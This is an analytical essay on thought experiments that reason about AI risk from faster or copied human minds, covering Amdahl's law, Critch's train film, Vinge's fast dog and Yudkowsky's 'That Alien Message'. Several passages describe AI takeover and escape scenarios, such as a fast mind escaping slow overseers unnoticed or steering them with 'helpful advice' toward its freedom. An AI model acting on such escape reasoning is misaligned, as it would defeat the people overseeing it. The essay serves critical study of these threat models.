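# Arguments from amplified human minds in the debate over AI risk

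## What an argument from amplified human minds is

An argument from amplified human minds draws conclusions about advanced AI by asking what people could do if their minds ran faster, existed in thousands of copies, or lived inside a computer. These arguments come up often in the debate over AI risk, mainly in disagreements about how fast AI could improve and whether humans could keep control of it.

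Suppose a researcher lives through a full year every day. The writer Gwern Branwen examines a case like this in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. Her thinking feels normal to her, but her subjective time (time as she lives through it) runs 365 times as fast as the clock outside, so her colleagues receive a year of her work each day. Within a month she has done thirty years of work, and it seems obvious that she would be far ahead of them. If an AI system did research as well as she does and thought as fast, it should get far ahead of them too.

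Every argument in this family has the same three steps: imagine the minds, judge what they could do, carry the judgement over to AI. The imagining and the judging belong to thought experiments in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual course as setting up a situation in the imagination, letting it run, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. Carrying the judgement over to AI is an extra step and needs its own defence, because a judgement can be right about the imagined people and wrong about AI. A difference that has this effect is a disanalogy. (Some people object to reasoning about AI by analogy at all, which is a separate dispute.)

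Arguments from amplified human minds start with people because most of us have a feel for what a capable person gets done in a year, while nobody has one for what some future AI system gets done in an afternoon. The physicist Ernst Mach, whose account the encyclopedia summarises, held that thought experiments draw on this kind of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. But nobody has met a person who thinks 365 times as fast as the rest of us, and a feel for ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. The Roman poet Lucretius, for example, imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. Either the spear flies on or something stops it, and that something must itself be in space, so he concluded that space is infinite. The reasoning seems convincing, but it is wrong because a space can be finite and have no edge, as a circle does.

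### Intuition pumps and Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment designed to produce a particular judgement in the listener. He was criticising the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions, so well that readers outside take the answers for a native speaker's. The person understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running such a program would not understand it either.

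Dennett meant the label "intuition pump" as a criticism of Searle, though not of the method. In *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett (1996) explained that intuition pumps are fine if people use them correctly, but "they're not arguments, they're stories." In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett (2013) passes on advice from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter for telling good ones from bad. Hofstadter suggests treating the story as a device with many settings and "turn[ing] all the knobs" to see whether it still produces the same judgement. If the judgement disappears when someone changes a detail that ought to be irrelevant, that detail was producing it.

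In a talk filmed for the website Big Think, Dennett altered a thought experiment by Greene and Cohen. They had imagined a man, Mr. Puppet, whom evil scientists design for a life of crime, and they expected readers to agree that he is not responsible for what he does. Dennett removed the scientists, changed the crime from a drug killing to the murder of a witness to an embezzlement, and renamed the man Captain Autonomy. The example then lost most of its force, although none of these changes should have mattered. Dennett added that his version does not prove the man responsible.

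Speed is one of five features of the Chinese room that Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in *The Mind's I*, say can be varied. The other four are the system's material, its physical size, the level of detail at which it imitates a brain, and the kind of being who carries out the steps. Searle's version is slow, with one operation every few seconds, and at that rate a reply might take a century. It is hard to believe that anything so slow understands. The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a fast version, in which a woman's neurons can no longer signal to one another and a tiny, extremely fast demon delivers every signal for them, so that her brain runs just as it did before. Searle granted that her neurons still have the right causal powers. Haugeland also changed the size and the material, so the two stories do not isolate the effect of speed, but they do suggest that people's readiness to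 attribute a mind to a system depends partly on how fast it works.

Varying the details of a thought experiment shows which ones drive a judgement, but people still have to argue about whether those details should drive it. Searle exposed this limit in a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. Dennett complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made the system sound trivially small, and proposed picturing the Library of Congress and its whole staff instead. Searle answered that size didn't matter, since a library has no more means of attaching meaning to the symbols than one person has.

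Reducing the researcher's speedup from 365 to 100 makes little difference, since she still pulls far ahead, but changing her field can matter a great deal. If she is a mathematician, the judgement still holds. If she tests drugs on patients who live at ordinary speed, she spends most of her subjective years waiting for them to respond. Cutting off her contact with colleagues also slows her down, because a mistake that someone else would have caught in a day can now set her back a year. The judgement therefore depends much more on the kind of work, which the story doesn't emphasise, than on the exact speed.

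Dennett adds, as a rule of thumb, that the further a story departs from reality, the less anyone can learn from it. He had in mind things like a cow that gives birth to a shark. A mind on faster hardware departs less from reality, and parts of the story can be measured. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, read Dennett's whole method as treating intuitions as starting points that people revise as the science comes in. On that reading, people should revise their judgements about fast researchers to fit data on what slows research down.

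### Speed, number and quality

"Amplified" can refer to several changes to a mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, however long they take, just as humans can do intellectual tasks that other animals cannot.

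Speed helps more than number when work is serial, with steps that must follow one another, rather than parallel, with steps that many workers can do at once. The two are easy to confuse because ten people and one person at ten times the speed both supply ten times as much thinking. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person who runs ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A group also has to put effort into communicating. On that reasoning, a fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can. The one exception in the guide is that groups often have a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single person lacks.

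Quality is harder to use in these arguments than speed or number. According to the guide, it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. It is also hard to build an intuition pump around quality, because listeners can picture having more time or more colleagues but not having a thought beyond human reach. That is probably why most of the well-known cases use only speed and number. People who use these cases can then present them as conservative, since real AI might be better in quality as well.

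### What a speedup buys: Amdahl's law

The drug-testing researcher ran into a bottleneck, a part of the task that does not speed up and so limits the speed of the whole. Amdahl's law gives the size of that limit. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and Branwen applies it to sped-up people.

Let the whole task take one unit of time at ordinary speed. Call *p* the share of that time which speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does. The share that does not speed up still takes 1 − *p*. The rest now takes *p*/*s*. The overall speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new:

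S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the researcher, *s* is 365. Here is what she gains on a project that would take an ordinary person a year:

| Share that speeds up (*p*) | Overall speedup (*S*) | Time for a one-year project | Limit of *S* for an infinitely fast mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | 183 days | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 9.8 | 37 days | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 79 | 4.6 days | 100 |

If half of the project consists of waiting for cells to grow, thinking 365 times as fast at most halves the calendar time, and thinking a million times as fast would hardly improve on that. To speed up the whole project by even half that factor of 365, she needs about 99.7 per cent of the work to go at the faster speed. Past a certain point, the overall speedup depends mainly on *p*, the share of the work that speeds up, even though the impressive number in the story is *s*, how much faster she thinks.

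People's guesses at *p* differ widely. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops, which amounts to a large *p* for progress as a whole. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) suggests a smaller *p*, based on simulations that compare an ordinary agent with a superintelligent one. When the remaining work was easy, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast, since even random attempts soon hit on something useful. With 75 per cent noise it finished 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent wasted time on dead ends. The superintelligent agent was no quicker than before, needing 13 steps instead of 12. The paper argues that a large advantage requires a large and confusing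 set of hypotheses, but that sorting through those in the physical world requires experiments, which take time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

The figures of 1.8 and 7.5 come from small simulations and depend on their setup, so they don't estimate *p* for biology or chip design. The simulations do illustrate a limit of Amdahl's formula, which assumes that a faster mind goes through the same steps as before. A *better* mind may skip some steps by choosing the one experiment worth running out of twenty, and a larger group may run all twenty at once. Quality and number can therefore both shorten the part of a task that speed alone cannot, though the last necessary experiment still takes the same amount of time.

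### From imagined people to AI

Many of these arguments imagine people running on computers, because biological neurons cannot be made to run 365 times faster. An emulation, also called an "em" or "upload", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Bostrom's reason for expecting such minds to be fast is that digital components work about ten million times faster than neurons. Branwen cautions that power and heat would keep the real speedup well below what such comparisons suggest.

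An emulation is convenient for these arguments because it has a human character and is also software. The listener can ask what a person would do in its place, and its owner can copy it or run it faster. AI systems can also be copied and run faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that copying an AI system can include its memory state, the equivalent of a lifetime's experience, and that identical copies can pass what they learn directly to one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines AI researchers spending the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics only five years old. The human character carries over less easily, because an AI system has whatever wishes and scruples its training gives it, whereas an emulation inherits those of the person whose brain was scanned.

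The arguments are usually about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the dispute is over how long that takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) lays out the range of opinion by asking how much further improvement each improvement in an AI's thinking leads to. He borrows the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. With *k* below one, progress dies out because each gain is harder to achieve than the last. With *k* slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. With *k* well above one, the AI improves itself on short timescales without waiting for new chip factories, a scenario called "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to introduce the question and does not claim that minds behave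 like uranium.

*Takeover* means AI systems gaining power over humanity that people cannot take back. It differs from takeoff. AI could quickly surpass human ability yet remain under human control, and a very large number of AI systems no smarter than people could seize power without a takeoff.

Arguments about AI takeover often have an "all the more so" form, which logicians call *a fortiori*. Suppose a listener agrees that ten thousand emulated people, each thinking 365 times as fast as we do, could overpower the rest of humanity if they chose to. Then AI that matches those people in every relevant ability would be dangerous too, and AI that surpasses them would be more so. This form is attractive because the speaker has to claim only that AI will match the emulated people, and doesn't have to describe a superintelligence or predict its inventions.

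That claim rests on two premises. The first, *matching ability*, is that AI can do everything the imagined people would rely on. Superhuman mathematics does not make up for lacking a skill that the imagined people are assumed to have, such as sticking to a plan for years or keeping a secret among thousands. The second, *matching willingness to act*, is that AI would be as willing to act as those people. Without it, the conclusion is only that AI could take over, not that it would. Listeners who hear about captive emulations fill in the motive themselves, because anyone can see why a prisoner would want to get out. For AI, somebody has to argue for the motive separately, whether it comes from the system's own goals or from a person who gives it orders.

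What the AI must be willing to do depends on the argument's conclusion. To speed up research, it only has to do the work its developers give it, but to take over, it has to act against people who are trying to stop it, or help one group of people against the rest. If one of the premises is false, the argument fails, but that doesn't show that AI is safe. A system that lacks some human ability might still do harm in a way that no group of humans could.

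## Speed alone: the slow-motion film and the fast dog

The simplest way to amplify a mind is to change only its speed. To explain why AI might be dangerous, the AI researcher Andrew Critch shows people slow-motion footage, shot from an arriving train, of passengers waiting on a station platform. Almost nobody moves. He then asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions ten million times faster than we do. Those systems would live through ten million years while people stood about like plants or rocks. On this comparison, humans are to AI as plants are to humans, and human civilisation has not shown much regard for plants.

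Critch turned to the film because specific stories kept failing to persuade people. They would ask how AI could go wrong, hear a story, think of a way to prevent that disaster, and go back to believing there was no risk. Pointing to a difference in speed lets a speaker suggest many disasters without committing to one. It also gives the listener nothing specific to check, and one reader of Critch's proposal asked for at least one concrete attack that a fast AI could carry out and humans could not.

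Critch reports trying the plant comparison on about 30 people and showing the film to roughly half of them. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison, and those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably more time thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. This is weak evidence that the film engages people better than talk alone, since Critch both made the pitch and judged the reactions, and he describes no controls. Everyone heard the comparison, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of an ordinary conversation about AI. A misleading film might also have engaged people just as well, and Critch did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

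The film's speed is also in doubt. Critch's readers understood it to be slowed 100 times, but one of them noticed that the film-maker, Adam Magyar, shot it at 1,300 frames a second and that the video plays at 50, which means it is slowed 26 times. The lower figure is more believable because the clip lasts about two minutes, so the train would have stopped in 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds if the film were slowed 100 times.

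Slowed ten million times, those 4.6 seconds would take about a year and a half to watch, so viewers are reacting to a speed gap nearly 400,000 times smaller than the one Critch describes. If a factor of 26 already makes people look like plants, raising it to ten million adds little to the impression. But a mind 26 times as fast as ours gets two minutes to think while a train pulls in, which is a real advantage but much smaller than our advantage over a shrub.

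### Where the ten million comes from

The figure comes from dividing one frequency by another. A computer chip runs at about 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second, and a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second:

10⁹ / 10² = 10⁷

The neuron firing rate in this ratio is uncertain. Critch's readers estimate that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and the median neuron about once, which would make the ratio a million or a billion, respectively.

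Whichever number one picks, the ratio compares single components, and a thought needs a great many of them working together. The brain's billions of neurons all work at the same time, while a chip uses up a lot of its speed doing much of the equivalent work in sequence. One reader pointed out that modern hardware had trouble running the best models for picking out objects in video at even 60 frames a second, and those models were much smaller than the AI systems people worry about.

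The ratio makes more sense as a margin for inefficiency. If chips are ten million times faster than neurons, engineers can be 100,000 times worse than the brain at making the parts work in parallel and still build a mind 100 times as fast as ours. Several people who rejected a ten-million-fold speedup accepted a 100-fold one and thought the argument mostly still held.

A speedup of 100 times is also more plausible than one of ten million because of the energy needed and the heat produced. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine equally efficient per thought would need 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, to think 100 times as fast. To think ten million times as fast, it would need 200 megawatts, enough for a large data centre, and would have to shed all that power as heat. Critch has elsewhere given a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times, and considers the low end almost certain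 and the high end only conceivable.

### Moving bodies and making phone calls

Thinking 100 times as fast does not let anyone move 100 times as fast. The kinetic energy of a moving body is

E = ½mv²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so 100 times the speed takes 100², or 10,000, times the energy. A 70-kilogram person walking at 1.4 metres a second has about 70 joules of kinetic energy. At 140 metres a second the same person has nearly 700,000. Reaching that speed in a hundredth of the usual time takes a million times the power. If the walker normally needs one second to get going, the acceleration is now about 1,400 times that of gravity, which no human body and few machines would survive.

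Existing machines also have limits. Suppose a military drone has to wait for an operator's permission before it fires. An AI that takes over the drone removes that wait, which may be most of the delay, but the drone flies no faster. As with the sped-up researcher, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup.

However, much can be done through communication alone. A fast AI on the telephone would have time between sentences to look up facts and consider each reply from several angles, without the other person noticing a pause. A mind 1,000 times as fast as ours could also hold 1,000 conversations at once, give each a full person's attention, and end any that were going badly. It might hold 1,000 paid jobs the same way, use the money to set up companies, and hire people to do physical work.

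The people on those calls still listen and answer at their own pace. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), speech carries about 39 bits of information a second across 17 languages, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Speakers of faster languages pack less into each syllable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives a lower average for casual English conversation, about 13 bits a second, because a listener who follows the context can guess much of what comes next. A person who needs a week to decide still takes a week, and even a ten-second answer lasts almost three hours for a mind 1,000 times as fast as ours.

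A plan that depends on people has to wait for them, even if thousands of such plans can run at once. How much protection this delay gives depends on how many decisions still go through people. Companies and armies have a reason to reduce that number, because those that let AI decide without waiting for approval can act sooner than rivals that don't.

### Vinge's fast dog

All of this assumes a mind worth speeding up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog whose mind ran extremely fast would ever arrive at a human insight, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". He used the example to separate "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves something more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be like.

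Vinge thought weak superhumanity was unsafe. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He understates the wait. If the masters take one minute to read a message and act on it, the prisoner waits almost two years for the result, so a few years allow very few exchanges. But Vinge also expected such a mind to last a few weeks of outside time before burning out, which would be tens of thousands of years to the prisoner.

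A fast dog confined to the same house would never write any helpful advice. The prisoner is dangerous because people can plan and persuade, and speed gives the prisoner more time to do both. However fast an AI is, the premise that its abilities match a person's still needs its own defence.

The dog example doesn't establish where the threshold lies. A person who lived a thousand years could accomplish a great deal, since people can write down what they learn and build on it. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might also do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Today's leading AI models are well beyond a dog's intellectual abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of them, describes the model doing engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate AI agents. The useful question about such a model is which abilities it still lacks,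 because running it faster won't necessarily supply them.

Critch's plant comparison looks weaker beside the dog, because humans differ from plants in quality as well as speed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) argues that sped-up video of growing plants contains signs of intelligence that we miss at normal speed. But even a vine running ten million times as fast would be very unlikely to start farming. People have power over plants mainly because people can plan. A viewer who concludes from the film that AI will be to us as we are to plants is assuming an enormous gap in quality, which the film gives no reason to believe in.

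### How fast current models read and write

Measurements from 2026 give better estimates of speed than the ratio of chips to neurons. They are in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, speaks 150 and types 40, or about 5, 3 and 1 tokens a second.

The research group Epoch AI measured how much longer a model takes to start answering when its prompt gets longer. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.13 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.22 seconds for Claude Opus 5, which works out to about 78,000 and 46,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slows down on long prompts, from about 44,000 tokens a second at a length of 100,000 tokens to 23,000 at a million, according to Epoch's fitted curve. Models can read this fast because they process input tokens in parallel. But the main tests ran with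 reasoning switched off and a prompt that asked only for the word "OK", so these figures don't include any time spent thinking about the text.

Models write far more slowly, since they have to produce tokens one after another. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports measured speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second in *GPT-6 Astra* and 55 to 69 in *Claude Fable 5.1*. Users can pay for more speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on chips from Cerebras.

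| Activity | Model, tokens a second | Person, tokens a second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 23,000 to 78,000 | about 5 | about 4,000 to 15,000 |
| Writing, compared with speech | 45 to 69 | about 3 | about 14 to 21 |
| Writing, compared with typing | 45 to 69 | about 1 | about 50 to 80 |
| Ultrafast writing, compared with speech | up to 750 | about 3 | up to about 225 |

The writing rate is the better guide to how fast these models think, because they reason by producing tokens before they answer. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to produce about 9,000 tokens of reasoning. A person would need about 45 minutes to say that much aloud, though silent human thought may run at a different speed from speech. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, which found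 that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits a second, counting only information that changes the outcome of the task. *Ultra Instinct* converts this into one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024, which is close to the typing figure.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. Language models are also slowest at controlling movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while models manage 0.2 to 0.4 even without stopping to reason. The models were 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model decided what to do.

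Some of the same models avoided the problem by writing a short program to control the robot, and the best one balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. A mind does not have to be fast at everything if it can write fast code for the tasks that require speed.

Speedups are harder to calculate for whole tasks. GPT-6 Astra takes 3 to 19 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, depending on the effort setting, and about 40 minutes per computer-use task in OpenAI's simulations, but neither figure gives a speedup without human times for the same tasks. A rough estimate is possible for simple jobs, such as reading a 100,000-token report and writing a 1,000-token summary. This would take GPT-6 Astra about 25 seconds if it didn't stop to reason, and a person about five and a half hours, so the model is about 800 times as fast. On a job that is almost entirely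 writing, it is only about 50 times as fast as a typist.

A realistic speedup is therefore in the thousands for reading and in the tens for reasoning and writing, rising to the hundreds on special hardware. All of these measurements are far below ten million. Magyar's film, slowed by a factor of 26, gives a fair picture of how slowly people talk and type compared with a current model.

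## A fast civilisation watched by slow aliens: "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, tells his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) from the fast side of the speed gap, rather than the slow side as in Critch's film. The fast minds are a whole human civilisation, and at first nobody in it knows that it is fast.

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, so potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The light from every change reaches Earth precisely on schedule, so the display seems meant for Earth. People start recording the changes as ones for brighter and zeros for dimmer.

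They soon find structure. The second 32 bits differ from the first 32 in only 7 places, where random data would differ in about 16. After nearly five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence starts to repeat itself approximately. That suggests a picture with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. When the stars stop flickering, a month and a half after they began, there are 256 rows:

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

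This is half a megabyte, about the size of a small photo file. After years of work, there are two leading theories. In one, the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, flattened the way a photograph flattens three dimensions into two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. People can easily invent a theory that fits data they have already seen, so they sometimes give the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never looked at the sequence and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

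Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to refute the automaton theories, because the bits fit five-dimensional objects that have moved slightly. Physicists write equations for the motion. They make major revisions when the third grid arrives a decade later, since detecting acceleration takes three snapshots. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

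Millennia later, the humans realise that the grids are frames of a video in which creatures with tentacles move objects around and make signs, apparently to teach the word "rock". They conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are slow and rather dim, with geniuses who might pass for undergraduates on Earth. The humans escape the aliens' control without the aliens suspecting anything. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans and three days for the aliens.

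The humans in this parable stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky stipulates that the hardware melts whenever the humans try to build a powerful AI of their own, so they have to rely on human minds.

### Sixty billion times

Comparing the two clocks gives the speedup:

(5 × 10⁸ years × 365 days) / 3 days ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

That is a speedup of about 60 billion, or 6,000 times Critch's figure from comparing chips with neurons. More than 1,900 years pass on Earth during one second for the aliens. The ten years between frames are about five thousandths of a second for them, so their camera takes about 190 frames a second, which is fast but not absurd.

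The speedup is far beyond any computer we could build soon. The brain uses 20 watts, so at the same efficiency, one person thinking 60 billion times as fast would need 1.2 terawatts, about a third of the electricity the world generates. Yudkowsky gives the aliens a universe whose physics allows far better computers than ours does.

The story makes two claims, though readers tend to come away with only the impression that a slow species would be helpless. The first is that minds learn far less from what they observe than the data would allow, so a better mind could learn a great deal from very little evidence. The second is that slow overseers could not follow what fast minds were doing.

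Hofstadter's advice to turn the knobs helps separate the claim about evidence from the claim about oversight. Suppose the humans run only 100 times as fast as the aliens. They still need just five grids to work out the physics, because that depends on how well they think about each grid, not on how much time passes for the aliens. The claim about evidence therefore doesn't depend on the speedup. But ten years of studying the first grid now takes five weeks of the aliens' time, and after three of the aliens' days the humans have had less than a year to do anything, so the claim about oversight depends heavily on the speedup.

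### What one bit can tell

Yudkowsky makes the claim about evidence in reply to people who object that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. He agrees that there is a limit. On average, each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability.

To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about whether the next star will brighten or dim, and that the hypotheses predicting "bright" have a total probability of *q*. With probability *q* the star brightens, and the hypotheses that predicted "dim", with weight 1 − *q*, drop out. With probability 1 − *q* it dims, and the others, with weight *q*, drop out. The expected share eliminated is

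q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than one half, and reaches that only when *q* is one half. If *q* is 0.9, the expected share is only 0.18. A star that behaves as nearly everyone predicted teaches them little, and that is why a repetitive message carries less information than its length suggests.

Repeated halving is still powerful, since thirty perfectly informative bits can pick out one hypothesis from a billion. An analyst who eliminates a quarter of the hypotheses with each bit, instead of half, needs 72 bits, and one who eliminates a thousandth needs about 20,700. Most of us are probably closer to the last of these, or worse. Yudkowsky complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume the limit must be near what they are used to. He points out that a supernova's power is also limited, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it.

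Yudkowsky's model of perfect use of evidence is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates them all with each new bit. Doing this exactly would take infinite computing power. It sets a limit on what can be inferred from the data without accounting for the computation needed, so a real mind could run out of computing power long before it had used all the information available. Yudkowsky suspects that no mind will ever come close to this limit, though he wouldn't bet on it at extreme odds.

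The success of the story's physicists is not evidence for any of this, because Yudkowsky decided what the fifth grid would look like. The story reminded some readers of *His Master's Voice*, a novel by Stanisław Lem in which scientists also try to decode a message from the stars and largely fail. There has been at least one small real test, a 2022 contest in which members of the forum LessWrong tried to interpret an unlabelled block of binary data. One of them reports having worked out what was going on in it. That is impressive, but whoever made the data used the same mathematics and kind of computer as the contestants, which a five-dimensional alien would not.

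### The falling apple

Yudkowsky also imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning one that adjusts its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, watching a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though it might still favour Newton's theory. If it saw a bent blade of grass, it might guess relativity from the first frame. He reasons that the laws of physics are not all that complicated, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry behind general relativity before Einstein needed it.

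In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, wrote a long investigation of this passage. titotal is interested in the claim that the AI gives Einstein's theory a decent probability *because of what it saw*. On another reading, the AI merely comes up with Einstein's equations while playing with mathematics. titotal sets that reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations without deducing anything.

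titotal grants quite a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could work out that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame it could start on theories of acceleration. But the returns then shrink quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Extra data help only if they bear on the question, and a superb camera with its lens cap on records very little.

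What the webcam cannot show is that masses attract each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, the force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, the width of a dozen or so hydrogen atoms. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because of a slip in the division, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational force between the two apples. Henry Cavendish did measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but it took a deliberate experiment with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep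 out draughts.

On video, two falling apples drop side by side without visibly moving toward each other, which if anything counts against Newton. There are simpler explanations: the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an object out of shot that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Relativity is even harder to infer, since its early support came from effects such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of less than a sixtieth of a degree per century.

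titotal had also played a trick. The article opens with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might get from these to relativity. Both turn out to be computer graphics, from software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that receives a few images has no way to be sure that its own are any different.

Some readers replied that titotal had assumed Newton's theory was simpler than Einstein's. The two theories predict the same motion at the scale of an apple, so the choice between them depends on simplicity, and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. Physicists don't judge laws by how easy they are to compute, though a programmer simulating a falling apple would certainly leave relativity out for that reason. titotal conceded that relativity was arguably the simplest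 explanation of everything *Einstein* knew, which included electromagnetism and the evidence on the speed of light, but an AI with three frames has none of that to explain.

Others looked for clues in the rest of the image. Shadows reveal the light source, and drops of water on the apple bend the light. The existence of a camera implies a universe that can produce somebody to build one. Even a computer-generated apple had a maker who lived under some laws of physics. These points are valid but limited, because a webcam records only three colour values at each point, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Besides the laws of physics, the AI's hypothesis has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that description may be much longer than the laws themselves.

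One of the story's first readers suggested giving a program a picture of bent grass or three frames of a falling ball to see whether it would produce anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky answered that anyone with an AI capable of this would either have solved the safety problem already or be as good as dead. But the reader had in mind a limited program, not a full AI, and a result from such a program would have been useful.

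titotal seems to me right about the apple. The wider claim about evidence doesn't need it, however, and one reader who defended relativity's simplicity declined to defend the three frames. No real AI would start from so little, as titotal also says. Language models train on a large part of what people have written, physics textbooks included. The humans in the story don't start from nothing either. They bring to the first grid thousands of years of mathematics, and a physical world in which they learned what a projection is.

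The case that matters in practice is a mind that already knows most of human science, which could probably learn more than we would from a small amount of *new* data. But titotal's main point, that the observations have to be the right ones, still applies. If nobody has made them yet, even a superintelligence has to wait for them, as the drug-testing researcher did.

### The person in the box

In a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky used the idea of a speed gap without the puzzle about inferring physics from evidence. He asked readers to picture an entire alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people do, initially confined to computers, in a world of creatures that seem to it very stupid and very slow. The AI is now the alien, and the speedup is thousands of times smaller than in the story.

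He tried another version that year in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview of more than three hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast, with one person in place of the civilisation. He asked Fridman to imagine himself in a box, thinking much faster than the aliens outside, and to reason from there. Fridman kept changing the subject, Yudkowsky kept trying to bring him back, and some listeners found the exchange painful.

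Part of the trouble was that Fridman had to invent a plan on the spot with a large audience listening, whereas a reader of the story only has to follow decades of work by its physicists and cryptographers. One listener thought it would have gone better if Yudkowsky had offered Fridman a few options to choose from. In the discussion of the post *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with Lex*, another listener felt that none of the analogies was accurate and that each man was struggling to understand the other. Yudkowsky said at the end of the interview that he worried he had left many fundamental questions unaddressed.

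The story also gives its humans a reason to act, which the box does not. They learn that their whole world depends on a machine belonging to careless strangers, whereas a man who finds himself in a box may have no quarrel with anyone. One listener asked why the mind in the box would be impatient, given that it is code and need not grow old. A person would find a wait of 1,900 years between one second and the next unbearable, but a program can stop running until the reply comes. The thought experiment takes for granted what motives an AI would have, whether a person's or quite alien ones.

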